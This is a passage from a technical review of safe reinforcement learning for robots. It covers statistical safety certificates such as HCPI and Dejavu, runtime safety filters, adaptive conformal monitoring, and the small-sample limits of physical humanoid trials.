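A failed or weak test can also show where the policy needs more training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) extends PAS in this direction. Unlike CRABS, its method does not need a list of forbidden states, because it labels whole runs as safe or unsafe.

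Prashant and Easwaran first train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on images of the system. A second network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image to a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into images. They then sample 1,000 runs and fit two linear barriers to the compressed states. The strict barrier encloses a small region in which they expect few violations, and the lenient barrier encloses a larger one. They call the states between the two barriers tentatively unsafe.

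In the second phase, the algorithm generates images of tentatively unsafe states, finds initial states whose runs led to similar states, and continues training from those initial states. An engineer with a configurable simulator can instead start runs in the tentatively unsafe states. Afterwards, Prashant and Easwaran recompute the bounds.

The table shows lower and upper bounds on the violation rate for runs, at 99.9% confidence. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole is a cart that balances a pole. Every method in the second phase continued from a PPO policy and trained for another 100,000 runs.

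| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Then more PPO | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Then curriculum adversarial training | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Then training between the barriers | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Training between the barriers gave the lowest upper bound in both environments. It also raised the average reward (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole. But an upper bound of 15% or 18% would be far too high for a robot near people.

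The barriers help choose where to train, but as in PAS, the guarantee does not need them. Counting unsafe runs among 1,000 gives an interval at most about 10 percentage points wide at this confidence, whatever the true rate, so the number of samples alone does not explain the 30-point interval for Ant after the first phase. The lower figure in each interval is not a guaranteed minimum, because the scenario theorem behind both figures only gives upper bounds on violation rates.

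Prashant and Easwaran assume that the training runs from each initial state are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, although they cite differences between training and deployment as one reason such bounds are loose. The second phase makes the assumption harder to satisfy because it deliberately changes how often training starts from each initial state. The final test must use the starting distribution that the policy will face in deployment.

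### Testing a policy before it acts

Testing the new policy on a physical robot can cause the accidents the test is meant to prevent. Importance weighting avoids this by estimating how the new policy would perform from runs of an old, safe one.

Suppose a cart's old policy brakes late in 20% of runs and its new policy would do so in 40%. A run has a cost of 1 if the cart brakes late and 0 otherwise. In 100 runs of the old policy, about 20 have a cost of 1. The new policy is twice as likely to brake late, so each of these costs is multiplied by 2. The weighted average over the 100 runs is about 0.4, which estimates the new policy's expected cost without running it.

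For a run with many decisions, the weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. Ten actions that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a weight of 1,024, so a few runs can dominate the average. The method also requires the old policy to have some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this estimate into a test called HCPI. The user sets a minimum performance, and the algorithm must return a policy below that minimum with probability at most β. The algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. Thomas and colleagues explain that testing even two candidates on the same data could double the error rate.

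They offer an exact bound and two approximate ones that need less data. On the mountain car task, the exact bound led to a better policy after 900 runs. With β = 5%, the measured error rate over all methods was at most 0.6% on mountain car and zero on a grid world and a digital marketing task.

HCPI can also run repeatedly, with each accepted policy collecting data for the next. The version with a guarantee for each test discards its test data after accepting a policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend another version, which keeps the data and reuses them to test later candidates. Those candidates then depend indirectly on the data used to test them, because the old test data affect which policy runs next and that policy's runs shape the next candidate. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small.

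"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) stated that the probability of accepting any bad policy in k rounds is at most 2β. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to k·β in the paper's errata. At β = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Dejavu: one failure budget for all future tests

An operator who keeps improving a policy does not know in advance how many tests there will be. Tian and Ramdas, in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2021), developed methods that limit the probability of any false positive in an unlimited sequence of tests. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and tests them on runs of a safe baseline policy in the real environment, which they call production.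 It works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, and freeze it.
2. Weight the costs in the baseline's production runs to estimate the candidate's expected cost.
3. Compute an upper bound on this expected cost and collect more baseline runs until the bound is below the limit or the test gives up.
4. If the candidate passes, make it the new baseline and start collecting new data. Otherwise, keep the baseline and its data and train another candidate.

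Steps 2 and 3 do not use the simulator, so a poor simulator cannot make the bound wrong. It can only produce candidates that fail or need more data to pass.

The bound in step 3 comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets, run after run, that the weighted cost is below the limit on average. If the candidate's true expected cost is at or above the limit, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/β dollars is at most β. Dejavu accepts the candidate when the money reaches that amount, which is 20 dollars for β = 5%. Because the inequality covers the whole sequence of bets, the engineer can check the result after every batch of runs and stop at the first success, whereas with an ordinary test each check would add another chance of a false pass.

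The engineer also chooses a total failure budget for all future tests, which is 0.075 in the experiments. Dejavu releases 1/2 of it for the first baseline, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the budget never runs out. Each baseline's share covers all candidates tested against it, and Dejavu fixes how to divide the share before collecting any data from that baseline.

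When a candidate passes, its share of the error budget moves to the next test without increasing the total risk. If the candidate was safe, the test made no error and did not use its share. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, so further errors add nothing to the risk. After a long series of successes, the error probability allowed per test approaches 0.048 instead of falling towards zero.

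The initial policy might also be unsafe, and a separate test of that policy has a 0.025 probability of error. Overall, Dejavu guarantees that, with probability at least 90%, no policy it ever deploys has an expected cost above the limit.

This guarantee requires that the engineer not use production data from the current baseline to train or select candidates. The engineer therefore cannot use those data to improve the simulator either, until a candidate has passed and the baseline has changed.

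### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in three environments, with 20 random seeds each. For "production" they used a second simulator with different parameters, so the tests involved no physical system.

| Environment | Each step costs 1 if | Limit on expected discounted cost | Changes in "production" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | a running robot exceeds 3.21 m/s | 5 | stronger motors, different mass and damping |
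| PointGoal | a robot enters a hazard | 8 | the same, plus a one-step delay |
| IcyLake | an agent steps on an icy tile | 1.4 | moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |

In a comparison of Dejavu with three other methods, CPO, which trains directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. SPiDR and HCPI stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, and HCPI hardly improved on the initial policy.

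These comparisons do not isolate the quality of the tests, because the methods also differed in how they trained and used production data. HCPI had to train its candidates on a fifth of its production data, while Dejavu trained in a simulator. SPiDR used no production data in the reported runs, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty by trying several values, each on three production seeds. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million of the 10 million allowed production steps on HalfCheetahVelocity and 8.65 million on PointGoal.

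Tangri and Calliess name this demand for data as the main limitation. By their formula for the minimum number of runs, the first test in HalfCheetahVelocity, which has an error probability of 0.019, needs at least 2,100 runs on average to accept a candidate with an expected cost of 4 when the limit is 5. Even a candidate with no cost needs about 420. Each test can add at most 1,024 runs, so Dejavu tends to accept only candidates well below the limit.

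Dejavu stayed within its 10% guarantee in all three environments. But 20 seeds are too few to confirm such a guarantee independently, because even if no unsafe policy had been deployed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%.

### Bounded weights and expected costs

The theorem requires that no importance weight in a run exceeds a known cap, which is about 2.7 in the experiments. Dejavu reduces larger weights to the cap, so it underestimates the candidate's cost. Tangri and Calliess measure this effect by the average weight after capping, which is exactly 1 if the assumption holds. It was below 1 in all three environments.

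They also give a formula for the largest cost that capping could hide. The table applies this formula to the reported averages, assuming that the loss is spread evenly over the steps of a run.

| Environment | Average weight after capping | Largest hidden cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| PointGoal | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The hidden cost reaches these values only if every affected step has the maximum cost, which is unlikely. But the theorem does not exclude it, so the 90% guarantee does not strictly apply to these experiments. The measured costs of the deployed policies are better evidence that they were safe. A higher cap would reduce the hidden cost, but the test would need more data. Keeping each candidate closer to the baseline would also reduce it, but the policy would improve more slowly.

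The test adds an allowance for costs after the last recorded step. In IcyLake, with runs of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this allowance would be 36.6, so no candidate could meet a limit of 1.4. The reported results make sense only if costs end with the run, which would make the allowance zero.

Even when all assumptions hold, Dejavu limits the expected cost rather than the violation rate. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a robot that always exceeds the speed limit has a discounted cost of 100. A cost limit of 5 therefore allows a robot to speed about 5% of the time, and it may do so in every run.

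An engineer could adapt the test to violations by giving a penalty of 1 to only the first forbidden state in a run, over a fixed horizon and without discounting. The expected total penalty is then the probability that a run contains a violation. The test would need about 2,150 baseline runs to certify a rate of at most 1% with the same cap and error probability, even if the candidate never causes a violation. Testing the candidate directly would take about 400 runs, but the candidate could cause real violations during them.

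The same test could cover a policy with a safety filter. If the baseline and the candidate use the same filter, the engineer can treat it as part of the environment and compute the weights from the actions that each policy proposes. This works even if the filter's barrier is not valid everywhere, because the test measures the costs that remain with the filter on.

Dejavu also assumes independent runs, a fixed starting distribution and dynamics that do not change. Tangri and Calliess note that many production systems operate without resets and change over time.

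## Filtering and monitoring during operation

The results of a test before deployment, such as Dejavu's, apply to the conditions under which the engineer collected the data. A safety filter runs on the robot and checks every action, so it can respond to conditions that no test covered. In each control cycle, it estimates the state from sensor readings, takes the policy's proposed action, checks the barrier condition, and passes on either that action or a corrected one. An error at any of these steps can cause a safety violation, even if the barrier is valid.

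### What can go wrong in one control cycle

Suppose the cart's sensor reads 9.5 metres per second when the real speed is 10. The computed stopping distance is then about 9 metres instead of 10, so h = d − v²/10 is about 1 metre too high. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows more generally that a state error of size e changes the barrier condition by at most L·e, where L depends on how fast the dynamics and the barrier vary and grows with the size of the action. An engineer who knows an upper limit on e can subtract L times that limit as a margin.

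Sensor readings can also be out of date. The robot in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) has a laser scanner that delivers about seven scans a second. At that rate, a cart moving at 10 metres per second covers 1.4 metres between scans. If the cart's filter computes h = 0 from a scan taken 1.4 metres earlier, the true value of h is −1.4, and the cart hits the wall at almost 4 metres per second even under full braking. Li's robot walks at only a quarter of a metre per second, so it moves less than 4 centimetres between scans.

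The filter holds each action until the next cycle, although the continuous-time barrier condition assumes that it can adjust the action at every instant. Suppose a robot walks along the wall of a round room 4 metres wide, at 1 metre per second, and its filter checks the direction every 0.1 seconds. A step that starts parallel to the wall ends 2.5 millimetres beyond it. A theorem in *CBF-RL* bounds the accumulated shortfall in h for a simple model in which the robot moves exactly as commanded, and the bound shrinks to zero as the time step gets shorter.

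Real robots do not move exactly as commanded. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a humanoid robot with a filter based on a simple model that assumes they do. Depending on the filter's settings, the robot either collided with an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach its goal.

The corrected action may be impossible to carry out. *CBF-RL* computes it with a short formula that omits actuator limits, instead of solving the filter's quadratic program numerically. For the cart at 9 metres from the wall, such a formula would call for more braking than the brakes can deliver. When the learned set of safe actions is empty, the filter in *FAITH* (2026) moves toward the action with the smallest predicted peak harm. This is a sensible response to an emergency, but a barrier certificate no longer applies.

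Finally, the barrier protects only against dangers that the engineer specified. Yang and colleagues model obstacles as cylinders with a radius of 0.3 metres and reserve 0.38 metres around the robot's centre of mass, so an arm that reaches further can hit something while h is still positive. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) presents a filter that protects several parts of a robot whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into actions. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, compared with 36% and 49% for two other filters.

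### Correcting the model with data from operation

An engineer can record how the robot actually moves and use the difference from the model to correct the barrier condition. An early version is the method of Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProBF*. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to the part of ḣ that the original model misses. With a predicted correction m and a standard deviation s, the filter requires

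ḣ from the original model + m − δ·s + α(h) ≥ 0.

A larger δ makes the filter more cautious where it has little data. In the main simulation, where a Segway must not tip over, δ started at 1. For a normal distribution, this means the true condition holds with a probability of only 84% at a single check. If no action satisfied the requirement, the algorithm lowered δ for the rest of the run.

Kumar and colleagues trained the method ten times and tested each result from ten starting points. On the Segway, 24% of the test runs contained a violation, compared with 47% for a neural network that predicted the correction without its uncertainty. On a simulated quadrotor, the figures were 11% and 39%, excluding one failed training run for each method. Uncertainty estimates helped, but violations were still far too frequent to match the "high probability" of safety that the method guarantees if its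 statistical model is correct.

Yang and colleagues collected about six minutes of walking data for each of two controllers. They trained a generative network to predict the difference between commanded and actual motion from the last four states and commands. The filter requires E[h(x⁺)] ≥ κ·h(x), as in PECTS, but computes κ automatically by solving Freedman's bound for the value that achieves a user-set exit probability over the next K steps.

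Close to obstacles, there may be no κ that meets the user's target. If h is zero at the start of the period, the bound is 100% for every κ, and if h is small and positive, the bound can stay above the target whatever κ is. Yang and colleagues estimate the maximum variance used in the bound from recorded data and the maximum one-step drop in h from the robot's step length, so the resulting guarantee has no stated confidence level. Their proof for the barrier constraint covers a single obstacle.

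The risk adds up over longer runs. Each simulated run had 2,000 steps, or 200 periods of 10 steps. To keep the total risk for a run below 1%, the user would have to set the risk per period to 0.005%. Yang and colleagues report that violations stayed well below the target, but they measured the share of steps with h below zero, not the share of runs with a violation. If five of their 100 runs had each included 40 steps in the forbidden region, the measured rate would have been 0.1%, although 5% of runs would have contained a violation.

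### What adaptive conformal methods guarantee

The conformal calibration described earlier fixes its error margin before deployment and requires that new samples come from the same distribution. Adaptive conformal methods keep adjusting the margin during operation. In the simplest version, the filter compares its prediction with what happened after every step. A miss is a step in which the error exceeded the margin q. For a target miss rate r and a step size η, the update is

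new q = q + η·(1 − r) after a miss, and new q = q − η·r otherwise.

Adding up all changes over T steps gives

misses/T = r + (final q − initial q)/(η·T).

If no error can be larger than E, misses stop once the margin q reaches E, so q never rises above E + η. If q starts between 0 and E, the miss rate is at most r + (E + η)/(η·T), which approaches r over time. The derivation makes no assumption about probabilities, so the result holds even if the robot's surroundings change in ways the engineer did not foresee, and the engineer does not need to know the size of a distribution shift.

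However, the guarantee is weak at any particular moment. With r = 1%, E = 1 metre, η = 0.05 metres and 50 steps per second, it limits the miss rate to 3.1% over the first 20 seconds and 1.01% over the first hour. The one-hour limit still permits about 1,800 misses. Up to 21 of them can occur in a row, and in that time a cart moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 4 metres.

Quiet periods reduce the protection further. While predictions are almost perfect, the margin falls by 0.0005 metres per step, so a margin of half a metre disappears in 20 seconds. A robot that has just crossed an empty hall may therefore reach a busy corridor with no margin. The long-run miss rate can be correct even if the misses are concentrated in the few moments when they matter.

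*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this idea to decide when a learned safety policy should take over from the task policy. The method limits the long-run share of steps in which the task policy stays in control and the learned safety value then falls below a threshold. Because this limit applies only over the long run, it does not rule out a violation at any given step. The paper also acknowledges that the learned value only approximates true safety, so the guarantee does not limit how often real violations occur unless that value is accurate.

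*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) considers several robots that predict each other's movements. It bounds the long-run average gap between the barrier constraints the filter uses and the ones it should use. Like a limit on average cost, this bound allows a large error in a single step.

### Recognising danger and unfamiliar states

Some filters learn which states are dangerous directly from failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains five neural networks to estimate the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure over the next H steps. The filter combines the most pessimistic estimates and changes an action that would make predicted safety fall too fast. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the networks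 were harder to train and the filter became too cautious.

Disagreement between the five networks serves as a sign of an unfamiliar state, and it rose when the robot moved from the flat ground used in training to uneven ground. The filter relaxes its constraint when disagreement rises, whereas the filter in *ProBF* becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. The relaxation is usually small, and it mainly prevents huge corrections where no action would help much. With the paper's settings and a disagreement of 0.3, the filter makes 99% of the required correction if a unit change in the action changes predicted safety by 0.1, and about half of the correction if it changes predicted safety by only 0.01.

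With the filter, the robot completed more runs under pushes and motor noise than with an ordinary policy or a neural barrier. But the networks classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground, and 17.6% on uneven ground. The reported accuracy on flat ground was 62%, but it should have been at least 92% if the networks misclassified only 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones. All of these tests were in simulation.

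Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, start from the fact that a noisy system usually fails eventually. For a fixed policy, the probability of surviving t steps from state x is approximately

c·φ(x)·γᵗ

when t is large. The number γ describes the policy as a whole, and φ(x) compares starting states. Jang and colleagues train a network to estimate γ and a version of φ that also scores actions.

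One experiment used the scores to filter the actions of a robot arm that pours almonds into a pan. At each step, the policy proposed 50 actions and the arm took the one with the tenth-highest score. Choosing the highest score worked less well because it favoured actions unlike those in the training data, where the scores are unreliable. Jang and colleagues warn that the method may fail to distinguish safe regions from regions with hardly any data. The scores also describe the behaviour that produced the training data, and the filter changes that behaviour.

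### Filtering during training

A filter that runs during training can prevent accidents while the policy is still learning. A common objection is that it also restricts exploration and leads to a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this cost disappears if the filter is perfect. Consider the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid the forbidden states forever, with certainty. At every state in this set, a perfect filter must

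1. replace every action that could lead out of the set with one that cannot;
2. leave all other actions unchanged.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter does not change a policy that chooses only safe actions, so the best safe policy is still available. It turns any other policy into a safe one, so no policy can get more reward than the best safe policy by proposing unsafe actions. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has found the best safe policy, as long as the same filter runs in operation. The theorem also requires every run to start inside the set and the dynamics and rewards to stay the same over time.

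In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. But a learned barrier is rarely perfect in the theorem's sense. If its region is too small, the policy may earn less reward, and if it includes a state from which failure is unavoidable, the policy may violate safety. With unbounded noise, the set of states from which safety can be guaranteed is usually empty.

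Even a valid barrier can violate the second requirement by intervening too early. When the cart is 14 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, its filter makes it brake at 3 metres per second squared. A perfect filter would let the cart accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, because it could still stop 2.6 metres from the wall.

*CBF-RL* shows why the filter must stay on. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated navigation tasks that each policy completed.

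| Training | Filter on in operation | Filter off in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not tested | 51.4% |
| With filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With changed reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| With both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter on, changing the reward made almost no difference, which is consistent with the theorem. With the filter off, the policy trained only with the filter did worse than the ordinary policy, probably because the filter had always corrected its mistakes during training. The policy trained with both the filter and the changed reward still failed in about 7% of tasks when the filter was off, so training alone did not replace the runtime check.

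*SAGE* (2026) tests a barrier filter on tasks where several simulated robots carry an object together. The filter reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps but lowered the success rate from 67% to 59%. A training method designed for use with the filter raised the success rate to 71% and cut collisions to 0.5 per thousand steps. At that rate, half of all 1,000-step runs would still contain a collision if each collision lasted one step and no run had more than one.

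### Trials on physical robots

Several of these methods have run on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall. With the filter of Yang and colleagues, the robot walked past fixed obstacles without contact and moved among pedestrians outdoors. With a policy from *CBF-RL* and no filter running, it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with 30-centimetre-high steps, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. Neither paper reports the number of trials, so these demonstrations do not support a bound on the violation rate. *FAITH* describes its G1 tests as qualitative and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

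Li's filter for the same robot learns a reachability value, an estimate of the smallest safety margin that the best policy could maintain from now on. It replaces the walking command when this value is too low. Li placed a bin close to the robot's path in ten fixed configurations and tested each filter in all of them, before and after further training on 157 recorded walks of the real robot.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a wheeled robot, also with ten arrangements of obstacles per method. The paper's two filters learned only from synthetic warehouse data. The table shows the results of both studies and the highest failure rate consistent with each count at 99% confidence.

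| Robot and filter | Failures in 10 runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no filter | 10 | 100% |
| Humanoid, camera, before real data | 8 | 98% |
| Humanoid, camera, after real data | 5 | 85% |
| Humanoid, laser scanner and camera, before real data | 2 | 61% |
| Humanoid, laser scanner and camera, after real data | 1 | 50% |
| Wheeled robot, either filter | 0 | 37% |

For the humanoid, a failure is a collision. For the wheeled robot, it is a run that did not reach the goal.

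Ten runs are enough to show that the best filters help. If the laser-and-camera filter made no difference, a split as uneven as ten collisions against one would occur by chance about 0.006% of the time. On the wheeled robot, the planner that both filters corrected completed at most four of ten runs without them. However, there are too few runs to show that the additional real data helped. Even if the data made no difference, the camera filter's collisions would drop from eight to five or fewer by chance about 17% of the time.

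The collision rates in Li's simulations were 49% without a filter, 30% with the camera filter and 18% with both sensors. The tests on the real robot were harder because it always walked towards the bin. Compared with no filter, the camera filter prevented 39% of collisions in simulation but only 20% on the real robot before the additional training. The filter with both sensors prevented 63% in simulation and 80% on the real robot. Li concludes that the laser scanner transfers better from simulation than the camera.

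The filters also look safer when judged only by collisions than when judged by their specification. Li's safety signal becomes negative within 1 metre of an obstacle. With the best filter, the robot's closest distance to the centre of the bin averaged 0.68 metres, so most runs probably entered the forbidden zone, although only one ended in a collision. The wheeled robot's barrier values also fell slightly below zero at times, but it hit nothing because its designers had enlarged the obstacles in the model to leave a physical buffer.

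The almond-pouring arm had 20 trials per setting. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 21% at 99% confidence. Certifying a rate of at most 1% at the same confidence would take about 460 runs without a failure. At 2 metres per run, the humanoid would need about an hour of walking, plus the time to reset it between runs.
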